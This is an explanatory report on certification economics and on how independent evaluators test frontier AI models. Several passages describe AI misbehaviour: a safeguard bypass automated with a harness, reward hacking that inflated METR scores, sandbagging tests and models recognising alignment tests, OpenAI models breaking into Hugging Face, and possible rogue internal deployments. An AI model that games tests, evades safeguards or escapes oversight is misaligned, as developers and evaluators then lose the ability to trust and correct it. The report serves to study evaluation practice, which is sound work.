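A certification fee can also drive away good sellers before bad ones. A seller of a good product has a 90 percent chance of passing, and a pass lets them sell it for about 9 more than it cost, so applying is worth about 8. A seller of a bad product has only a 20 percent chance, but a pass would raise the price from 40 to 89, so applying is worth almost 10. If the certifier charged every applicant 9, the good sellers would be the first to stop applying. A more lenient test widens the gap. If 40 percent of bad products passed, applying would be worth 1.4 to a good seller and 16.6 to a bad one.

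### Why sellers do not simply prove their quality

If sellers could prove their quality for free, there would be little need for outside verdicts. The good sellers in the example would provide proof and charge up to 100, and buyers would conclude that any seller who offered no proof had a bad product. With many grades of quality, this happens in stages, a process economists call unraveling.

In *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Autor (2004) uses the example of 100 bullfrogs around a pond on a dark night to explain how silence can reveal low quality. Females prefer males with deep croaks and assume that any silent male has the average croak of the silent group. Every frog with a deeper croak than that average therefore gains by croaking. Once those frogs have croaked, the average among the silent frogs is lower, so the better half of them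 gain by croaking too. This continues until only the frog with the highest croak has no reason to make a sound, and females can infer its croak from its silence.

This argument depends on strong assumptions. If they held for AI systems, nobody would have to force developers to publish test results, because customers would assume the worst about anything missing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions, including that quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. But AI developers often do not know how their own systems will behave in unusual situations, and a system can be good at one task and poor at another. Customers who have never heard of a test will also draw no conclusion from a missing result.

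Cost alone can stop the process partway. In another of Autor's examples, buyers value paintings at one and a half times what they are worth to their owners, and an appraisal costs $5,000. An appraisal therefore pays for itself only if the painting is worth at least $10,000 to its owner, and cheaper paintings go unsold.

Unraveling often fails in practice even when disclosure is cheap. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Mathios, who found that many producers of higher-fat salad dressings left the fat content off the label until a US law required it. Fat levels varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest lost significant sales once labelling became mandatory. Only about half of American HMOs, a type of health plan, voluntarily published quality data through the industry's main accreditor, and some that supplied data told the accreditor not to publish it under their names.

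High-quality sellers sometimes withhold their ratings too. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58 percent of inspections led to an online grade, and that among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they did not need them. Customers who treated every missing grade as a bad sign would therefore have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants.

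Compulsory disclosure avoids this ambiguity, but it gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI developer that had to publish every dangerous behaviour it found would have a similar reason to test less, unless the rules also set a minimum amount of testing.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

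A certifier that cares only about profit may not publish everything it finds. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in one class of markets, a profit-seeking certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

A variation on the example shows how so little information can be worth so much money. Suppose the sellers have already paid to make all 200 products and have no other use for them. An accurate seal lets each of the 100 good sellers charge 100 instead of 40, so the certifier can charge each of them up to 60 and earn 6,000. But it could also sell the seal to all 200 sellers. Certified products would then be worth 70 on average, and if buyers assumed that any product without a seal was bad, every seller would pay up to 30 for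 one. The certifier would again earn 6,000, without testing anything.

It could not do this in the original example, where good sellers would leave if a seal were worth only 70. So a certifier has more reason to be accurate when good sellers can leave. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points to another limit on Lizzeri's result. Where producers choose how much to invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest. But *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) allows sellers' costs to depend on quality, as in the original example, and finds that a profit-maximising certifier still leaves part of the market uninformed.

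Many certifiers publish less than they know. *Coarse Grades* notes that those that issue only a pass or a fail, such as the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories, usually keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. A simple pass can be easier for a hurried shopper to use, so a lack of detail is not evidence of bad motives. But a researcher checking the verdict needs the detail, so publishing the pass or fail along with the exact results would serve both shoppers and researchers.

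Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But in later models that Dranove and Jin review, sellers can shop around and publish only their best result. The results the public sees will then be too favourable, even if every certifier is accurate on average. This is a particular risk for AI developers, who can choose from many benchmarks.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

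The best-known success story for public verdicts is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grades in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had not seen a grade at the door.

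Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied the change using three sets of data: every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which allowed Jin and Leslie to compare restaurants that had to display a grade with others that could choose. They reported three effects:

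- Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent.
- Revenue became sensitive to hygiene, and restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B. Before the grades, hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, and customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not account for the whole fall.

The illness result became influential far beyond Los Angeles. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61 percent of the debates they identified over adopting restaurant grades. They had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system in Seattle, but admissions varied too much to reliably detect even a 20 percent fall, so they looked into the Los Angeles figures.

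Ho and colleagues found a different explanation when they used hospital data from 1983 to 2009 instead of only 1995 to 1999. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had no such peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, they found nearly identical "effects" of grading in places that had not changed their grading.

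In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen relative to the rest of the state, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, the comparison that best accounts for the outbreak. The original claim could still be right if grading in Los Angeles had also reduced illness in neighbouring counties, but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question that idea in their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

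Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, but their doubt about the fall in illness affects how to read the higher inspection scores. Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient once a grade could cost a restaurant money, and they used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. Without that fall, the evidence that customers responded to the grades is stronger than the evidence that the food became safer. The doubt also weakens the exception that Ben-Shahar and Schneider made for hygiene grades in their case against disclosure.

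Evidence from drinking water better supports the idea that publicity improves quality. Dranove and Jin report a study of Massachusetts water suppliers after a 1996 law required larger utilities to send their customers reports on contaminants. Those utilities reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Few households can choose another water company, so the improvement probably came from embarrassment or political pressure.

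### Hospital report cards and privacy seals

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. Raw death rates would be unfair to hospitals that take the sickest patients, so the states adjusted the rates for patients' risk. Dranove and Jin illustrate the usual method with Medicare's measure for heart attacks, which divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number expected for patients like its own, then multiplies the result by the national death rate.

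The adjustment can only use what is in the records. Suppose two patients each have a 4 percent risk of dying in surgery according to their records, but the surgeon can see that one is much frailer and has a risk closer to 10 percent. Operating on the frail patient will probably make the surgeon's score worse, even if surgery is that patient's best chance. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) compared Medicare patients across the country and found that hospitals in the two states had become more selective about whom they operated on. Ho and colleagues summarise the study's conclusion as a net loss to society.

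Patients reacted less than hospitals did. Dranove and Jin cite research on New York in which highly ranked hospitals did not appear to gain a significant share of patients, although hospitals did gain or lose patients when a ranking contradicted their existing reputation. A verdict can therefore change a seller's behaviour, for better or worse, even when most buyers largely ignore it.

A similar distortion appeared in nursing homes, where the US government collected many measures of quality but published only some. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Lu, who found that the published measures improved only insignificantly, while the unpublished ones got worse. An AI developer graded on how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests could similarly make it refuse even harmless medical questions, or neglect problems that the grade leaves out.

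Privacy seals for websites failed in a different way. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data. According to Dranove and Jin, Edelman (2006) found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman blamed TRUSTe for issuing certificates without properly checking the applicants.

Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer attracts the wrong applicants. As the worked example shows, it can happen even when the certifier is honest, because a seal is worth more to a seller with something to hide, and a well-known company may not need one. Strict testing limits the problem because bad applicants are unlikely to pass. A seal based on a company's own answers to a questionnaire provides much weaker protection.

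### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lemons problem directly with simulated AI systems. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or let one of ten AI systems decide, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer.

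Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. (One sentence in the paper has lemons wrong 15 percent of the time, but its payoffs are based on lemons being right 15 percent of the time.) Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants saw a new set of systems after every decision so that they could not find a good one and stay with it.

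Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was useful but incomplete, because a third of the lemons scored well on tests despite poor training data. One group, which faced nine lemons, saw both accuracy and training data quality, so it could identify the one good system with certainty.

The accuracy labels changed which AI systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they used AI. With three lemons in the pool, people who saw labels earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than people who did not, equivalent to a little over one extra correct answer. The gain was 24 coins with six lemons and 8 coins with nine, though the 8-coin gain could have been due to chance. In the nine-lemon pool, three of the four systems with a high accuracy label were lemons, so the label had the same weakness as the certifier's pass in a market with too few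 good products.

People also misjudged when to use AI. Without full information, they should have delegated nearly always when there were three lemons and never when there were nine, but they delegated about 60 percent of decisions in the first case and 33 percent in the second. Feedback after every decision did little to correct this over 30 rounds.

The group with full information earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than the comparable group with no labels. But an accurate verdict was not enough to produce calibrated trust. The group delegated only 57.7 percent of its decisions, although a system that was right 90 percent of the time was always available and marked. This cost participants an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

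The setting was easier than real life in two ways. The labels were always truthful, with no sellers trying to influence them, and participants learned at once whether each answer was right, which makes the simulated systems experience goods. Someone who asks a real chatbot about pensions gets no such feedback and would probably learn even less. Experiments with labels on real AI products also raise questions about what people notice and understand.

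### How a verdict protects people who never read it

Very few people change their behaviour because of a published rating. Dranove and Jin describe a study of retired US government employees in which published ratings led only 0.7 percent to switch health plans. Those who switched gained an estimated $160 a year each, but the average gain across everyone was $1.11. That would be a poor return on the cost of producing ratings if they could help only the people who read them.

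A verdict benefits many more people when an institution acts on it for them. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical devices for a fee. Insurers wanted safe wiring because they paid for fire damage. Many US health insurers likewise refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack accreditation, which protects patients who have never heard of the accrediting body.

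The same could happen with AI. A hospital group could buy only diagnostic tools that an outside evaluator had tested, an insurer could refuse to cover companies that use untested ones, and an app store could reject uncertified chatbots for children. In the worked example, 190 products are on sale once certification is finished. A customer who ignores the certificates and picks a product at random has a 47 percent chance of getting a good one, but an 82 percent chance if the shop stocks only certified products.

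Lawmakers can also build on a certificate. *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), discusses LEED, a private rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings that legislators can refer to in building rules. NTIA suggests that AI certificates could even form the basis of a "safe harbor", which is legal protection for companies that meet the standard. That would encourage companies to apply, but it would also protect the makers of bad products that pass the test, and people harmed by those products might find it harder to sue.

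Institutional buyers protect other people only as far as their interests coincide. A hospital that could face a lawsuit over a missed tumour has good reason to check how accurate a diagnostic tool is. An employer choosing hiring software may care mostly about its price and speed, while any unfairness harms the rejected applicants. New York City's law on hiring tools addresses this by requiring an outside measurement whether or not the employer wants one.

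Mistakes also affect more of the market when many institutions rely on the same verdict. If every app store used the certifier in the example, they would all exclude the ten good products that failed and sell the 20 bad ones that passed. Evaluators can also come under pressure over their verdicts, as credit rating agencies have with bonds. Many large investors have rules that force them to sell a bond when its rating falls below a set grade, and selling in a hurry is expensive. Dranove and Jin note that such investors may therefore prefer rating agencies to smooth out changes in their ratings, which delays warnings to everyone else.

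## How independent evaluators test AI systems and what they can conclude

Unlike the certifier in the worked example, evaluators of real AI systems don't know the error rates of their tests, because nobody has a large collection of models already known to be safe or dangerous to try the tests on. They can only report what they tried, how much effort they put in, and what they had to accept without checking.

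The evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly get early access to models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much AI agents can do on their own. Apollo looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. AISI, a government body, tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well their safeguards hold up.

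METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of an evaluation from contract to publication. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in earlier years, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research.

### Contract and access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units developers use to meter model use), which METR spent mostly on data analysis.

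Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and must get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators regardless of their results, though some decline payment.

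The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend heavily on their access to the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer had. The table shows what further access adds.

| Access | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | "It did this", or "we could not make it do this in three weeks" |
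| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model seemed to notice the test or plan a deception |
| Safeguards removed | A version that answers harmful requests | What an attacker might get if the safeguards failed |
| Records and staff | Logs, incident reports, decisions, interviews | Whether the company followed its own rules |
| White-box | The model's inner workings | Whether there are signs of abilities that its answers conceal |

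### Choosing a risk and designing a test

METR chose to study the automation of AI research because that automation could leave developers less time to notice and fix problems. AISI concentrates on risks that could do the most harm, especially where government expertise helps. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that a test should follow a specific path to harm. If the worry is a novice attacker, the prompts should resemble those a novice would write, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with novices.

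AISI's quickest tests are sets of questions marked by another AI model, which AISI has calibrated against human experts. In agent tests, the model works through a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden "flag". Experts also probe the model by hand. Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence of misuse risk by comparing people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. A model can answer virology questions well without making a novice any more dangerous, and only an uplift study directly tests whether it does. These studies are slow and expensive.

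AISI therefore tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual testing, and experts spend several weeks on the most serious cases. This saves time, but if a quick test misses a dangerous ability, nobody runs the slower tests that might have found it. AISI regards the reliability of the lower tiers as an open question.

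An outside assessment does not have to involve a new test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, divides the work into three functions. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, "robustness" means testing the same safety claims by a different method, and "supplementation" means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. A company could describe any of these as third-party assessment, although supplementation is more like hiring a contractor than getting a second opinion.

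OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups could afford to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its method and results instead. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

METR's work at Anthropic included both confirmation and its own analysis. It reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. It also estimated the speed-up by comparing how fast scores on AECI had risen before and after October 2025. AECI is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Anthropic, that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

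### Elicitation, tools and budget

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do. A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a practice network, it needs software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it try again after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this software a "harness".

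The same model can fail a long task in one harness and finish it in another. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important details. Results also depend on the token budget. When AISI raised the limit in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the higher limit. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since an attacker with more money might get further.

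A test result applies to a model together with the tools, instructions and budget used in the test. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold, even if the model has the same name.

A low success rate can also look more reassuring than it should. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $50. Someone who keeps trying will pay on average:

$50 / 0.02 = $2,500 per successful attack

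That may be cheap for a criminal who expects to steal much more. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this figure when they can measure success over repeated attempts.

The right test setup depends on the claim an evaluator wants to support. To show what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. METR does this with its "time horizon", which measures how long a human would take to do the tasks that an agent can complete with a given reliability. When METR changed its tasks and software, it re-tested models to keep the scores comparable.

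To show that safeguards work, evaluators need to attack them as hard as a real adversary would. AISI's experts found one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the method after the safeguards blocked a request. A tester who tried only simple prompts would have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

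OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and in its playbook it asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through its own product, Codex. Stronger elicitation is not an obvious way to get a favorable report, because it tends to make a model look more dangerous, but it also makes the model look more capable, which may help sales. The playbook has a larger gap in that it does not settle how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and most of Apollo's work is testing what models tend to do.

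AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the ceiling of a model's abilities. It also warned that evaluators will overestimate a model if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so it uses separate tasks for the two steps.

### Running the test and interpreting the result

A score can be wrong even when the test runs smoothly. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

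A model's score can also be too high because its training data included the answers, or too low because the model refused a task it could have done or a missing file made a task impossible.

Models may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 percent of the samples, compared with none in the comparison cases. The scores alone cannot show whether the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested, in which case it might behave differently later.

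A test that finds no failures can still miss rare ones. If an evaluator runs 500 independent trials and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.994^500 is about 0.05). To rule out the earlier example's rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no failures, and the trials would have to resemble what real users ask.

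METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on judgements about how to do the analysis. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

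METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR judged the safety implications separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

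### Company review and publication

Before publication, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that relies on it.

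METR's access revealed information that the public could not see. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

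Findings lose more detail when others report them. AP (2026) summarized the study in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and the redactions.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But it mainly protects the company when users could act on the finding at once, such as a model's tendency to deceive them.

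### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. Some of the paper's more than forty authors are from METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out such audits. The levels apply to frontier companies, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Duration | What auditors assume | What auditors check |
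|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them is true | One system, through black-box access, with some internal documents and interviews |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The areas they sample are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Whether the company's own tests can be repeated, the tested model is the one in use, and staff follow policy |
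| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models, major training runs and important decisions as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Nobody has a way to cheat that well-funded experts have not thought of | Hardware, tamper-evident logs and physical sites, so as to catch deliberate deception |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not safety. An AAL-3 audit could show beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. If companies start to advertise their levels, many people will probably assume that a higher level means a safer product.

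Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, because most outside assessments in December 2025 did not reach it. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, as well as obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and has little chance of catching a company that hides something.

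METR's later work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 because it included eleven weeks on site, staff interviews and access to a private version of the risk report. But it covered one risk and relied on data from Anthropic, so it fell well short of an AAL-2 audit of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They want auditors to look at whole companies because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well protected, even though the company's staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. Or the chatbot may be secure while the company carelessly stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the chatbot's safeguards.

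AAL-3 is at best very difficult today. Auditors would have to account for a company's computing power well enough to rule out secret training of a large model, and the methods for doing this are immature. They would also need deep access without putting trade secrets at risk. Anthropic and AISI have tested secure environments for this, but only on small systems that were not in real use. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

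AAL-4 would require hardware that can produce proof of what it has been running, and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It is meant for situations where one side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

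They also very roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year.

### What tests before release miss

AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, but evaluators often have less time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers said they now had days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection with a usage cap, which rules out tests with anywhere near 30,000 trials. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

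Harder tests are also expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered a cybersecurity test based on serious software flaws that were not yet public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

Chan also said that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. More time for testing would not solve this, and more realistic tests may help only until models learn to recognise those too. Reasoning traces give evaluators some warning, as they did for Apollo, but only if the model writes that it has noticed the test.

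Testing just before release can also be too late. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue against testing only the finished model. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

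Outside testing is sparse. Brundage and colleagues found that it was concentrated among a few developers and rarely covered safeguards or company practices. Most of it concerns extreme risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, so people who hear that AISI has tested a chatbot learn little about the quality of its everyday advice.

Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer updates the model, adds a tool or loosens a filter. They recommend that evaluators state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Most assessments still describe a system at a single point in time.

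For reasons like these, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. AISI wrote this before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and it is unclear whether it still holds this view. Methods have improved, but the Frontier Model Forum still notes a lack of technical standards, which makes results from different evaluators hard to compare. OpenAI's playbook likewise calls elicitation an open area of research. A certificate for a narrow claim, such as resistance to a named set of attacks, is much easier to justify than a certificate that a model is safe.

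### When developers report on themselves

Most people who look for evidence about a model will find the developer's own report before any outside one. In 2025, these reports often did not support the safety conclusions that companies drew from them. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. The company still judged that o3 fell just short of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and it did not explain what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in this area and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison.

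Weak elicitation made some models look safer than they were. On AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts.

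Those models are old now, and reporting has changed since. By 2026, Anthropic was giving METR a private version of its risk report to review, and METR agreed with the report's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. The older cases are still a good reason to check whether a developer explains what result would have counted as dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators had begun to get deeper access before the Hugging Face incident. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the result, which no test of a public chatbot could have shown: AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a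 small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The paper proposes that they start with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

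OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

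These arrangements give outsiders much more access than a few days with a finished model would, but less than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder to hear from staff who disagree with the company, and they may be the most useful people to talk to.

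OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By early December, it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models might act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

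## How nonprofits grade AI companies

Apollo could work inside OpenAI only on terms that OpenAI accepted. But nonprofits that publish scorecards work mainly from public documents, so they can grade even companies that refuse to cooperate.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. In its first scorecard, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it said it wanted to "empower the public to discern genuine safety measures from empty claims". The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies.

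### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI chose 37 indicators, each a specific thing to find out about a company, and grouped them into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current Harms (9) combines results on four safety benchmarks with the company's record on matters such as privacy, safety incidents and military work.
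- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the company's published policy for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what the company publishes, which voluntary commitments it has joined and how it lobbies on safety laws.

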